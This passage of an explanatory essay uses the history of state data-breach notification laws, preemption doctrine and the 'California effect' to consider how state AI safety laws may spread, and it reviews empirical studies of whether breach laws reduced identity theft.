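# State technology laws before federal rules: what breach notification and privacy statutes suggest about state AI safety laws

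## How state and federal law divide the regulation of technology

Congress and state legislatures can both regulate the same technology, and the states have often moved first. In 2002, California passed a law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had leaked. By 2018 every state had such a law, but Congress still has not enacted a general one. State consumer privacy laws have followed a similar course since 2018. California, New York and Illinois have enacted closely matching laws on the companies that develop the most powerful AI models, again ahead of Congress. Whether the breach notification and privacy laws are a useful guide to the AI laws depends partly on constitutional law, which determines what a state may require of a company that sells nationwide and how Congress may intervene. It also depends on how much it costs a company to treat one state's residents differently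 from everyone else.

A state can regulate a product without a special grant of power because it has a general power to govern for public health, safety and welfare, which lawyers call the police power. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, and the most relevant here is the power to regulate commerce among the states. This division of powers does not exempt products that are sold in the same form everywhere. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), a Supreme Court case about the sale of pork in California, that companies that choose to sell in several states must normally obey the laws of each.

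### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which ranks federal law above any conflicting state law. *Federal Preemption*, by three attorneys at the Congressional Research Service (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), divides the case law into express preemption and several types of implied preemption. Preemption is express when Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate some matter. It is implied when judges infer it from the structure and purpose of a federal law.

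Field preemption occurs when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains for state law, as in nuclear safety. Conflict preemption occurs when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. The Supreme Court has found compliance with both laws impossible even where the company could have avoided the conflict by taking its product off the market. A statute with an express preemption clause can also preempt by implication, so it may displace more state law than the clause covers. Judges sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to override the states' police powers, but, as Adkins and colleagues show, the Supreme Court has applied that presumption in some cases and ignored it in others.

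When Congress sets a national standard, it matters a great deal whether states may go beyond it. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states may require more. The federal rate is $7.25 an hour, and a worker covered by both federal and state law gets the higher rate, according to the Department of Labor's *Minimum Wage* page. The department's *State Minimum Wage Laws* (2026) lists $16.90 for California and $7.25 for Texas. Georgia's own minimum is $5.15, but employers there who are subject to the federal law must still pay $7.25.

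The federal pesticide statute sets a ceiling on labelling requirements by barring states from imposing any "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. John Durnell, who had used the weedkiller Roundup for about twenty years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, sued its maker in a Missouri court for failing to warn of a cancer risk, and a jury awarded him more than $1 million. The federal Environmental Protection Agency had repeatedly concluded that Roundup's active ingredient was not likely to cause cancer, and had approved a label without a cancer warning. In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the federal statute preempted Durnell's claim, because a duty to warn under state tort law is also a labelling requirement.

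Even under this ceiling, a state may ban the pesticide altogether, as the Supreme Court noted in the same opinion, because the clause covers labels and packaging and leaves sale and use to the states. Under clauses with this wording, states can generally also keep duties identical to the federal ones and let injured people sue for damages when those duties are breached, even where federal law offers no such remedy. They cannot keep extra duties, even if a company could easily meet both sets of rules.

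Small differences in the wording of a preemption clause can greatly change which state laws it displaces, so the scope of a bill that "preempts state law" is unclear without reading the clause. A clause that preempts state laws "related to" a subject can cover laws that touch the subject only through their economic effects. The clause in the federal railroad safety statute is narrower and displaces state rules only once a federal rule is "covering" the same matter. Under that clause, the Supreme Court barred a claim that a train had been going too fast, because federal rules set maximum speeds, but allowed a claim about inadequate warning devices at the crossing.

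### State laws with effects outside the state

Even if Congress has done nothing, a company can challenge a state law under the Constitution. The Supreme Court has inferred a limit on the states from the clause that gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause, and its core is a rule against protectionism. In 1935, for example, the Court refused to enforce a New York law that worked much like a tariff. The law barred out-of-state dairy farmers from selling milk in the state for less than the minimum price that New York guaranteed to its own farmers.

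A law that treats in-state and out-of-state interests alike faces a more lenient test, from the 1970 case *Pike v. Bruce Church*. Courts uphold it unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. Some older opinions also contained language against state laws whose practical effect was to control commerce in other states. National industries that objected to California laws had an obvious reason to cite that language.

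Pork producers argued for a rule that would invalidate California's Proposition 12 because of its effects outside the state, though they conceded that it treated Californian farmers no better than anyone else. About 63% of those voting approved the measure in 2018. It bans the sale in California of whole pork from a breeding pig, or its immediate offspring, if the farmer kept the breeding pig in a space too small for it to lie down, stand up, stretch its limbs or turn around. California imports almost all the pork it eats, so most of the cost would fall on farms in other states. The producers estimated that production costs would rise by 9.2% at the farm.

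All nine justices rejected that argument. Gorsuch replied for the majority that many state laws, maybe most, affect behaviour in other states: income taxes lead people and companies to relocate, environmental rules influence where factories go, and libel and securities laws have effects well outside the states that enact them. A near-automatic ban on laws with such effects would put much ordinary state law in doubt.

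The Court split on the *Pike* test. Three justices thought judges could not weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. Four justices, including two of those three, thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden. The four dissenters would have sent the case back for a proper weighing. Proposition 12 survived by five votes to four, but the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) points out that five justices saw a plausible substantial burden and a different six regarded *Pike* balancing as a legitimate method, though no single opinion brought those two majorities together.

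The decision therefore strongly supports a state's power to set conditions on what companies sell inside its borders, as long as the conditions apply equally to all, even when outsiders bear most of the cost. It gives less support to other kinds of state law. The Supreme Court stressed that Proposition 12 applies only to products that companies choose to sell in California, and distinguished an older case about an Illinois securities law that reached deals taking place wholly elsewhere. It also distinguished cases about trucks and trains, where differing state rules on mud flaps or train length could obstruct the movement of goods. "Pigs are not trucks or trains," Justice Gorsuch wrote. The Congressional Research Service lists as unanswered what happens when two states impose contradictory requirements. These limits and open questions matter for any constitutional challenge to state AI laws,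 because a digital service is in some respects more like interstate transport than a product on a shelf, and a duty on how a company conducts itself differs somewhat from a condition on a product for sale.

Gorsuch also told the producers that they could take their complaint to Congress, which had the power to set a single national rule for pork. Members had introduced bills in 2015, 2017, 2018 and 2019 that might have displaced laws like California's, but Congress had passed none of them.

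### How one state's rule becomes a national default

In a part of the opinion that only four justices joined, Gorsuch wrote that under Proposition 12 a pork business could give all its pigs the required space, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there. Any company has the same three options when one state regulates first. If enough companies choose the first, the state's rule becomes a national default, a practice that companies follow everywhere because one or more states require it.

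In *Trading up*, the political scientist David Vogel (1995) called this the California effect. His main example was car emissions, where he argued that California had in practice led the other states since the early 1970s. A manufacturer must meet California's standard to sell in so large a market, and economies of scale then give it a reason to build all its cars to that standard.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. In *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) examined the overall cost of each state's pollution controls, not just those for cars, from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* reports evidence consistent with developing countries adopting stricter emission standards when they export cars and parts to places that have them.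 Both findings can be right, because a car sold in Los Angeles has to meet California's standard wherever it was built, whereas a factory in Ohio can sell to Californians without meeting California's rules on factory pollution.

Anu Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, a study of how European Union rules become global ones, tried to pin down when the effect should appear. Her conditions carry over to an American state fairly well:

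- The market is large enough that companies cannot sensibly give it up.
- The government has the capacity to enforce, with agencies that have the skill and authority to make breaking the rule expensive.
- It is willing to write strict rules. A lax rule has no pull, since a company that meets a stricter one elsewhere already complies.
- The rule applies to targets that cannot easily leave. Consumers stay where they live, while capital can move to a friendlier jurisdiction.
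- The product or conduct is costly to divide, so that serving different markets under different standards brings little gain.

Bradford (2021) explained in *The European Union in a globalised world* that the last condition matters most because it separates companies that adopt one standard from those that keep several. The obstacle to keeping several standards is sometimes legal, since two global companies cannot merge in one country and remain separate in another. It may also be technical, as when engineers have built privacy settings deep into a service. Often it is the expense of losing economies of scale. Some companies could keep several standards but choose one because they want a uniform brand or don't want customers in one place to see customers elsewhere treated better.

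The company's choice can be written as an inequality. Suppose it has decided to stay in the strict state. It pays to comply there whatever it does elsewhere, so that cost drops out of the comparison. Let *E* be the extra cost of applying the strict rule to its customers in all the other states. Let *V* be the cost of running separate versions, which includes building and maintaining a second product, sorting customers by residence, and paying for the mistakes. The company applies the strict rule everywhere when

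*E* < *V*

Suppose a company has 10 million customers, 1 million of them in a state with a strict law. Compliance costs $2 per customer per year, and maintaining separate versions of the product would cost $25 million a year. Extending the rule to the other 9 million customers costs only $18 million, so the company does it, and people in the other 49 states get a protection that their own legislatures never passed. If compliance costs $4 per customer instead, extending the rule costs $36 million, and the company keeps separate versions. If other states then copy the law exactly, until it covers 4 million customers, extending it to the remaining 6 million, still at $4 each, costs $24 million, and the company applies the rule to everyone.

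If the product cannot be divided, there is no *V* to compare. At $4 per customer, the company must either spend $40 million a year to comply for all 10 million customers or leave the strict state. Suppose each customer brings in $50 a year in profit before that expense. A state with 1 million customers brings in $50 million, so the company stays and complies nationwide. A state with 100,000 customers brings in $5 million, so the company leaves. Market size therefore determines whether a state's rule reaches the whole country or nobody. Some duties on AI developers come close to this case, because a company that tests a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it has done the test for every state at once.

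The inequality depends on one rule being the strictest, so that obeying it satisfies all the others. This is the case when state rules differ only in how much they require. If one state requires what another forbids, no single version of the product is legal in both, and the company has to sell different versions or leave one of the markets.

In Bradford's account, foreign governments can do little to stop European rules from spreading through markets. Her conditions also do not cover Congress's power to stop California's rules from spreading by passing a statute. Bradford observes that companies that have already adjusted to a strict foreign rule often lobby their own governments to adopt it, so that domestic rivals bear the same cost. An American company that has adjusted to a strict state rule can ask Congress to adopt it nationally, but it can also ask for a weaker national rule that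 states may not exceed.

The histories of breach notification and privacy law can supply what the invented numbers leave open. The faster other states copied the first law, the fewer customers remained outside it, which affected how much a uniform practice would cost. Companies could follow the strictest rule everywhere if the copies were similar enough. Otherwise they faced a patchwork, a set of laws on one subject that differ in scope, duties or enforcement. Companies may not have adopted a uniform practice even when it was cheap, so what they actually did needs to be checked separately. Congress could have set a floor or a ceiling at any time, so it also matters when it did and how those occasions differed from the ones when it left the states alone.

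## 2002 to 2018: breach notification spreads from California to every state

California passed the first breach notification law in the same year that its own government took weeks to tell its staff about a break-in.

### The payroll break-in and the bill

On 5 April 2002, an intruder got into a California state computer system that held payroll records, including employees' names and Social Security numbers. American lenders use these to identify borrowers, so a thief who has both can often borrow in someone else's name. State staff discovered the intrusion on 7 May, and the employees heard about it on 24 May. Government Technology's *Hearing Set on Cracked California State Computer System* (2002) put the number of employees at 260,000. They included the governor, Gray Davis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hackers Break Into State Personnel Computers*.

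The breach went undetected for a month. The state controller's office alerted a police task force the day it learned of the breach, but the public was not told for another seventeen days. The task force had advised against telling the public, saying publicity would hamper the criminal investigation.

Senate Bill 1386 (SB 1386) is older than the break-in, though reporters soon linked the two, as Washington Technology's *Infotech and the Law* (2003) did when the law took effect. Steve Peace, a Democratic state senator, introduced it on 12 February as a bill on the privacy of personal information. The Senate first passed it on 11 April, according to the legislative history in Plural Policy's *SB 1386* (2002), before anyone had noticed the intruder. After the news broke, Peace announced that his privacy committee would hold a hearing on the delay. By mid-June the bill required businesses to disclose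 breaches. The break-in probably helped that requirement pass.

The Investment Company Institute (2002), the fund industry's trade body, wrote to Peace on 14 June to oppose that duty. It called the bill vague and too broad, and predicted that it would cost Californians millions of dollars a year without preventing identity theft. The Assembly still passed the bill 78 to 0, and the Senate agreed to the final text 39 to 0. Davis signed it on 25 September 2002, and it took effect on 1 July 2003.

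### What SB 1386 required

The duty to notify applied to state agencies and to any person or company doing business in California that owned or licensed computerised personal data. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) defined personal information narrowly, as a name together with at least one of a Social Security number, a driving licence or state identity card number, or a bank or card number with any code needed to use it. A list of names and home addresses did not count, nor did information lawfully available to the public from government records.

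California required a company to notify residents if an unauthorised person had acquired their data, or if the company reasonably believed this had happened. The company had to notify them even if it thought harm was unlikely. If an employee opened the records in good faith for the company's purposes, that did not count as a breach.

California's law covered only unencrypted data, so a company that lost a laptop with encrypted records did not have to notify anyone. This gave companies a reason to encrypt, but the law did not define encryption or address the theft of encrypted data along with its key. Many states later required notice when both were stolen.

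SB 1386 required companies to give notice "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", but set no deadline in days. Companies could take the time needed to work out the scope of the breach and repair the system. They could also wait if a law enforcement agency determined that notice would impede a criminal investigation, as the task force had said it would in the payroll case. A contractor that stored data for another company had to tell the data's owner about a breach immediately, and the owner then had to tell the people affected.

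Notice normally meant a letter, or an electronic message that met federal rules on electronic records. If notice would cost more than $250,000 or go to more than 500,000 people, or if the company lacked contact details, it could instead email the people whose email addresses it had, post a notice on its website and inform the main statewide media.

Enforcement under California's act was light. Injured customers could sue for damages, and a court could order a business to stop violating the law, but the act set no fines and did not require companies to report breaches to any official. It also overrode all city and county rules on the subject, as a federal ceiling would override state rules.

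The duty to notify depended on where the customer lived, so a company in Georgia had to send a letter to a customer in Los Angeles but not to one in Atlanta. *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act*, an early law review article by Skinner, argued that the law was not yet a suitable template for national legislation. No other state enacted a similar law for two and a half years after the governor signed California's.

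### ChoicePoint

That changed with ChoicePoint, a data broker near Atlanta. It held billions of records about Americans and sold access to more than 50,000 customers, including insurers, landlords and debt collectors. Thieves applied to become customers under false credentials, and ChoicePoint approved them, so they did not need to hack into its systems.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, later described how easy this had been. According to its *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, and Other Equitable Relief* (2006), ChoicePoint accepted commercial mail drops as business addresses and accepted applications sent from the same fax number by supposedly separate companies. Law enforcement agencies had been sending ChoicePoint subpoenas about fraudulent accounts since 2001.

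Claims Journal's *ChoicePoint Notifies 144,778 of Theft; Nigerian Perpetrator Sentenced to 16 Months* (2005) gives ChoicePoint's own timeline. In October 2004 the company reported suspicious small business accounts in Los Angeles to the county sheriff. It said the lead investigator told it in November to wait until January to notify consumers. It got permission in late January and then wrote to about 35,000 Californians. Californians therefore waited about four months, mostly under the law's exception for criminal investigations.

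ChoicePoint at first sent no notices to people outside California, since no other state required them. In a statement quoted by AccessWDUN, a local news site in Georgia, the company said there was no evidence that the problem had spread beyond California. On 16 February 2005, ChoicePoint announced that it was sending 110,000 more letters to people in other states.

It is unclear whether pressure from other states led ChoicePoint to notify victims nationwide. Pew Charitable Trusts' *California law on ID theft seen as model* (2005) reported that the company agreed to do so only because attorneys general from 19 states had prodded it. ChoicePoint gave a different reason, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *ChoicePoint Struck by ID Theft Crime Ring* (2005): sheriff's investigators had told it that the fraud ring seemed to operate nationally. The Illinois attorney general's press release about the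 19-state letter, reproduced by the legal news site beSpacific, is also dated 16 February, so the letter and ChoicePoint's announcement came at almost the same time, and the dates do not show which came first. By the end of that week, attorneys general from 38 states wanted ChoicePoint to warn victims in their states, according to the Herald-Standard's *Calls for federal regulation grow with data retailer scandal*.

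ChoicePoint first wrote only to Californians, as the cost comparison in the previous section would predict. Sorting letters by address costs almost nothing, so this saved postage. Publicity then made it expensive to treat Californians differently. New York legislator James Brennan, for example, asked his state to suspend an $800,000 contract with ChoicePoint until it agreed to warn affected New Yorkers. If the political pressure did matter, this national practice arose largely because people in the other 49 states learned that Californians had been treated better, and economies of scale had little to do with it.

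Early reports put the total at about 145,000 people. In its complaint almost a year later, the FTC counted approximately 35,000 in California, 111,000 elsewhere and 17,000 whom the company notified later, for a total of about 163,000. It also linked at least 800 cases of identity theft to the fraud.

ChoicePoint settled with the FTC in January 2006 without admitting a violation. It agreed to pay a $10 million civil penalty, which the FTC described as its largest to date, and $5 million in redress for consumers, and to get an independent security audit every two years for 20 years. In May 2007 it settled with 44 attorneys general for another $500,000, according to the Arizona Attorney General's *Terry Goddard announces ID theft settlement ChoicePoint* (2007).

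The FTC's case against ChoicePoint relied on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which limits who may receive credit reports, and on the general federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. The FTC did not accuse the company of notifying people late, because no general federal law required notification. California's law had no fines of its own, but it brought to public attention conduct that federal law already prohibited.

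### From one law to fifty

Hamilton (2025), a survey in the *Houston Business and Tax Law Journal*, lists the year each state enacted its first breach notification law. Three of the dates look too late. The survey lists 2006 for Illinois and Ohio but cites bills from 2005 for both. It lists 2014 for Florida, but that year Florida replaced a law it had passed in 2005. The table gives the survey's figures and a corrected count.

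| Year | New laws, Hamilton's dates | New laws, corrected | Running total, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2003–2004 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2005 | 19 | 22 | 23 |
| 2006 | 13 | 11 | 34 |
| 2007 | 4 | 4 | 38 |
| 2008 | 6 | 6 | 44 |
| 2009 | 1 | 1 | 45 |
| 2010 | 1 | 1 | 46 |
| 2014 | 2 | 1 | 47 |
| 2017 | 1 | 1 | 48 |
| 2018 | 2 | 2 | 50 |

The Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, counted at least 23 state laws as of 4 January 2006, which supports the correction. TeachPrivacy, a privacy training site, quotes the passage that gives this count.

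Two thirds of the states passed breach notification laws in 2005 and 2006, but the last six did so between 2009 and 2018, starting with Missouri, Mississippi, Kentucky and New Mexico and ending with Alabama and South Dakota. For a company deciding whether to adopt one national practice, how many of its customers the laws cover matters more than how many states have them. The seven most populous states all had laws by the end of 2005, so a large national company already had to notify a great many of its customers, and the late states made little difference to its decision.

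### Why legislatures copied California

The ChoicePoint breach let state politicians point to victims in their own states. In April 2005 the Alaska Public Interest Research Group, AkPIRG (2005), told legislators that thieves had taken the data of about 250 Alaskans, and that only California's law had required ChoicePoint to notify that state's residents. Alaska did not pass its own law until 2008, but by early April 2005, 26 states were considering breach notification bills. Pew Charitable Trusts reported that many of the bills came at the urging of the state's attorney general. Further incidents kept the subject in the news, including one in March involving data held by LexisNexis.

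Attorneys general in states without a notification law had reason to want one, because they could only ask ChoicePoint to notify their residents, while California could require it.

Copying was also easy. Hayes (2020), in *Comparative Analysis of Data Breach Laws*, notes that bill drafters sometimes borrow language from other states' statutes, and that many state legislators work only part-time and have few staff. That made a template valuable, and SB 1386 was short and already in force. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of state legislators and companies that promotes pro-business laws, also published a model bill. Most of its provisions appear in a majority of the state laws, but Hayes warns that this does not show who copied whom. The council first posted its model in 2006, after 23 states had acted, so the bill cannot explain the first wave.

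Breach notification did not divide the parties much, and neither party needed full control of a state's government to pass a law. Hamilton found that at the time of enactment, Republicans controlled the government in 12 states and Democrats in 13, while control was divided in the other 25. Hamilton suggests that Congress might therefore be more likely to pass a breach law under divided government. The count alone does not support that conclusion, because divided government may have been common in the states at the time.

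The laws also cost the states little. Companies paid for the notification letters, and many legislatures relied on existing enforcement powers. Hayes found 24 laws that treat a violation as an unfair or deceptive business practice, which attorneys general could already pursue.

### What converged and what did not

Hayes compared the laws of the 50 states and the District of Columbia as they stood at the end of 2018, recording 121 features of each. Much of SB 1386 is still recognisable in them, which makes it a template statute, a law whose definitions and structure other states copy. Fifty of the 51 laws define a breach in terms of unauthorised acquisition of data, and 28 use California's phrase about compromising its "security, confidentiality, or integrity". Nearly all excuse employees who access data in good faith, and all 51 let companies delay notice for a police investigation. Every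 law except Wyoming's mentions encryption or secured data in some form.

The laws differ much more in the terms below. Hamilton supplies the figure for biometric data, such as fingerprints, and Hayes the rest.

| Term | SB 1386 in 2002 | State laws at the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric data | Not covered | Covered in 13 states |
| Risk-of-harm test | None | Most laws have one: 18 refer to harm, 14 to misuse of the data and 13 to identity theft or fraud, with some overlap |
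| Deadline in days | None | 16 laws: 30 days in two, 45 in ten, 60 in three, 90 in one |
| Notice to state officials | None | Required in 32 states |
| Private right of action | Yes | Created by 10 laws |

Other states were often stricter than California about deadlines and about notifying officials, but often more lenient about when a company had to give notice at all. Most did not copy California's private right of action, which lets individuals sue under the statute. More commonly, states left enforcement to the attorney general, as 38 states and the District of Columbia did. The count of ten with a private right of action probably understates how often people can sue, because laws on unfair business practices sometimes also let consumers sue.

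Under a risk-of-harm test, the company that lost the data usually decides whether the risk is high enough to require notice. Alabama requires notice only if the breach is likely to cause substantial harm, and South Carolina's law uses the phrase "material risk of harm". A company worried about its reputation has a reason to find the risk small, and only 11 states required it to document a decision not to notify. In the other states with such a test, officials might have no record of the decision.

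Some of these differences matter less in practice. Wisconsin's law does not require a notice to say what kind of personal information the thief took. Hayes expects that Wisconsin residents will often learn this anyway, because companies from other states have to tell their own customers and are likely to send the same letter to Wisconsin. This is how one state's rule becomes a national default, though Hayes did not collect the letters to test that expectation.

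Thirty-four of the state breach laws treat a company as compliant if it complies with certain other laws, such as the federal rules for banks or medical records. These provisions are federal equivalence clauses, which accept compliance with a federal standard in place of some of the state's own duties. They let a state avoid imposing two sets of rules on a bank or hospital without Congress having to preempt state law.

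### Early adopters kept amending

Hamilton found that 35 states had changed the content of their breach notification laws since first enacting them, and that 22 of those had changed the definition of personal information.

Only five states covered biometric data in their original breach notification laws. Another eight, all of which had passed their laws by 2008, added it later. Most fixed deadlines for notice were also added by amendment, in 12 of the 17 states that Hamilton counts as having one by 2018. Connecticut's 2005 law required notice without unreasonable delay but set no number of days. By 2018 the state allowed at most 90 days, and it has since cut the limit to 60.

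Hamilton also tested whether states that acted later started with stricter laws, by checking each original law for three provisions: coverage of biometric data, coverage of health data and a fixed deadline. Each additional year before enactment was associated with about 23% more of these provisions. Late adopters plausibly learned from earlier laws, but the 23% estimate is shaky because only ten states had any of the three provisions in their original laws, and the calculation treats Florida's strict 2014 replacement as a first law.

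California also kept changing its own statute. The California Board of Psychology (2013) described a bill, later enacted, that extended the law to information giving access to online accounts. But the state was slow to adopt a fixed deadline for notification. In April 2019 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2019) still described the duty in the words of 2002. A bill before the California Legislature (2019) that year proposed a 45-day limit, but the old wording remained.

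The largest states have since adopted 30-day limits. New York did so in an amendment of December 2024, effective immediately. From 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 446, enacted in 2025, requires companies to notify residents within 30 calendar days of discovering a breach. Companies may take longer to accommodate law enforcement or to establish the scope of the breach and restore the system. If the breach affects more than 500 Californians, they must also notify the attorney general within 15 days of telling consumers.

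These amendments made some states' laws more alike and others less alike. California's move to a 30-day deadline brought it into line with Colorado, Florida, New York and Washington, but further from the states that allow 45 or 60 days. A company that had built its procedure around 45 days, the most common deadline, had to change it. The laws have converged through states borrowing from one another, but the states have never settled on a single text.

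### One breach in five states

Suppose an online shop has 50,000 customers, with 10,000 in each of Alabama, California, Connecticut, Florida and Maryland. On 1 March it discovers that an intruder has copied an unencrypted file of their names and Social Security numbers. All five states' laws cover this data, and enough customers are affected in each state to require notice to its officials. The terms in the table come from Hayes and Hamilton, except California's deadline, which comes from the 2025 act. A real company would check for later amendments before relying on these terms.

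| State | Latest notice to residents | Can a low risk excuse the company? | Officials to notify | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 45 days | Yes, if substantial harm is unlikely | Attorney general | Attorney general only |
| California | 30 days | No | Attorney general | Officials and injured customers |
| Connecticut | 60 days | Yes, if harm is unlikely | Attorney general | Attorney general |
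| Florida | 30 days, or 45 with good cause | Yes, if harm is unlikely | Department of Legal Affairs | The state; no private right of action |
| Maryland | 45 days | Yes, if misuse is unlikely | Attorney general, before residents | Officials, through consumer protection law |

The company could run five separate procedures, but a lawyer would probably build one from the strictest terms:

1. Notify everyone, whatever the risk. California has no risk-of-harm test, so the company must write to its Californian customers in any case. If it writes to everyone, it does not have to defend a judgement that the risk was low in the other four states.
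2. Send all 50,000 letters by 31 March, 30 days after discovery. Some states start the clock later, for instance when the company finishes investigating, so counting from discovery is the safe choice.
3. Notify Maryland's attorney general before posting any letters. The company can notify the officials in the other four states at the same time.
4. Base the letter on the model notice in California's statute, and add whatever Alabama, Florida and Maryland require.

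All five states let a company notify people sooner than the law requires, or notify people it did not have to tell. A company that follows the strictest rule therefore complies with the others, and applying that rule everywhere adds little cost.

Connecticut requires the shop to provide free credit monitoring, a service that watches a person's credit file for signs of fraud. If monitoring costs $10 per person, covering the 10,000 customers in Connecticut costs $100,000 and covering everyone costs $500,000. Adding a separate page to the Connecticut letters costs almost nothing, so on cost alone the shop would offer monitoring only there, though it may offer it to everyone for the sake of its reputation. Some duties are therefore likely to become a national default while others in the same statute stay local.

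The company also has to file separately with each state, and its legal exposure differs by state. If every letter goes out two months late, an injured Californian can sue under California's breach law, while a customer in Alabama has to rely on the attorney general. A company can choose to follow one state's rules for customers everywhere, but doing so does not give customers in other states the right to sue when it breaks those rules.

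A company cannot always send the same breach notice to customers in every state. California requires the notice to include a general description of what happened, if the company can determine it, but Massachusetts forbids companies to describe the nature of the breach in notices to its residents. Because these rules conflict, a company with customers in both states has to write a separate letter for Massachusetts.

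## What breach notification laws achieved and what they cost

Joe Simitian, a California legislator who co-introduced the 2002 law, later said it had two purposes. People who learned that a thief had their data could protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit files so that nobody could open an account in their name. Companies would also have a reason to protect data better, to avoid sending breach notices. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly by comparing states that passed laws early with states that passed them late. Several found modest benefits and some found none.

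### Identity theft before and after the laws

The best-known estimate comes from Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* They grouped the FTC's monthly counts of identity theft complaints into half-years from 2002 to 2009, which gave 16 observations for each of the 50 states. By the end of 2009, 45 states had a breach notification law in force.

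*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari 2024) makes the simplest comparison of this kind, between identity theft reports per 100,000 people in Colorado, which adopted a law, and in New Mexico, which had none at the time.

| State | 2006 | 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado (law) | 92.5 | 89 | −3.5 |
| New Mexico (no law) | 83 | 87.5 | +4.5 |

Colorado's rate changed by 8 fewer reports than New Mexico's. If Colorado would otherwise have followed New Mexico's trend, its law prevented those 8 reports. One pair of states is weak evidence, because something else may have affected the rate in either state that year. But states adopted their laws at different times, so a researcher can repeat the comparison at each adoption date, which economists call a staggered-adoption design. The effects of unrelated local events should then tend to average out.

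Romanosky and colleagues made all the comparisons in a single regression, which in simplified form is

ln(*reports*) = *b* × *law* + *controls* + *state effect* + *period effect* + *error*

Here *law* equals 1 once a state's law is in force and 0 before. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as Arizona's higher rate than North Dakota's, and the period effect accounts for changes common to all states. The controls include income, unemployment, credit freeze laws and complaints about other kinds of fraud. The estimated coefficient *b* is −0.057, a fall of about 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. Romanosky and colleagues report a fall of 6.1% in the published abstract.

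They also checked whether the states with the most identity theft had passed their laws first, which could have distorted the comparison, and found no sign of it.

The estimate is not very robust. An early version of the study, with data to 2007, found a fall of only about 2%, according to *State Data Breach Notification Laws* by the security writer Bruce Schneier. iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* quotes that version's conclusion that the effect was not statistically significant. In the later version, using reports per 100,000 people instead of the logarithm of that rate reduces the fall to about 4%, which is only marginally significant. Stricter laws did not reduce reports more than weaker ones.

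The complaints are an imperfect measure because many victims never report the crime. A breach letter might also prompt someone to report a theft, which would hide part of a law's benefit. The researchers tried to account for this by counting mentions of identity theft in each state's newspapers, and the result held.

It is also unclear whether the 6% fall applies to all identity theft or only to theft caused by data breaches. The abstract describes the latter, but the regression counts all reported identity theft, including cases that began with a stolen wallet. According to the same abstract, breaches cause up to 35% of the thefts whose origin is known. If they caused 35% of all thefts, a 6.1% fall in the total would require thefts that began with a breach to fall by about 17%.

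### When a law protects people in other states

The comparison assumes that Colorado's law changes nothing in New Mexico. But a company that writes to all its customers because of Colorado's law warns New Mexicans too. Suppose these extra letters held New Mexico's increase to 4.5 reports per 100,000 people instead of 6.5. Colorado's reports would then also have risen by 6.5 without the law, so the law prevented 10 reports per 100,000 people there and 2 in New Mexico, but the comparison would still show 8. If the law had reduced identity theft equally in both states, the comparison would show no effect, however large the reduction. This method therefore works worst for a law that companies have come to follow nationwide.

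Romanosky and colleagues tested for spillover by checking whether each new law had less effect as more states adopted one, and found no significant pattern. They also noted that many breaches, such as those at schools and hospitals, affect residents of only one state. But their test would miss a change that reached every state at once. If publicity about ChoicePoint led companies across the country to improve their security in 2005, the benefit would be counted in the period effect instead of being credited to the laws. Kesari suggests that spillover may explain why some later adopters gained less from their laws.

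Another problem is using states that already have a law as the comparison group for states just adopting one. If the benefit is still growing in the early states, the regression counts that growth as part of the background trend and subtracts it from the later states' gains. Mihet (2024), who used the breach laws to study companies' financial decisions and innovation, accounts for this "forbidden comparison".

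### Which provisions mattered

Kesari extended the FTC series to 2020 and estimated the effect of individual provisions. He compared each state that adopted a provision with a synthetic version of that state, a weighted average of states without the provision that had followed a similar path before adoption. The estimated effect is the gap between the two after adoption. The table gives the averages.

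| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify | −5.6% |
| Notice to a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Deadline in days | −9.3% |
| Private right of action | −3.4% |
| Notice when encrypted data is stolen with its key | −11.5% |
| No exception for low-risk breaches | +4.9% |

The estimated effect of the basic duty to notify is almost the same as in the earlier study. The larger effects come from provisions that many states added later, which gives some support to letting states keep amending their laws. Kesari therefore argues that any federal breach law should set a minimum that states can exceed.

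The estimates in individual rows are less reliable than their decimals suggest. The summary of results gives no margins of error, and the synthetic states matched the real ones least closely in the analysis of deadlines. States sometimes add several provisions in one amendment, which makes it hard to tell which provision had the effect. Kesari compares his results with a 2016 regression study by Sullivan and Maniff. Both studies found less identity theft where companies had to notify regulators and credit agencies or where individuals could sue. They reached opposite conclusions about deadlines, encryption and exceptions for low-risk breaches.

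The finding on notice to regulators is therefore better supported, though the reason for it is uncertain. Companies may fear an investigation, or officials may be better than companies at reaching the public. The increase in the last row is harder to explain. People may get too many letters and stop reading them. Kesari suggests that an exception encourages good security, because a company that wants to use it must be able to investigate a breach and show that the risk is low.

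### Whether companies protected data better

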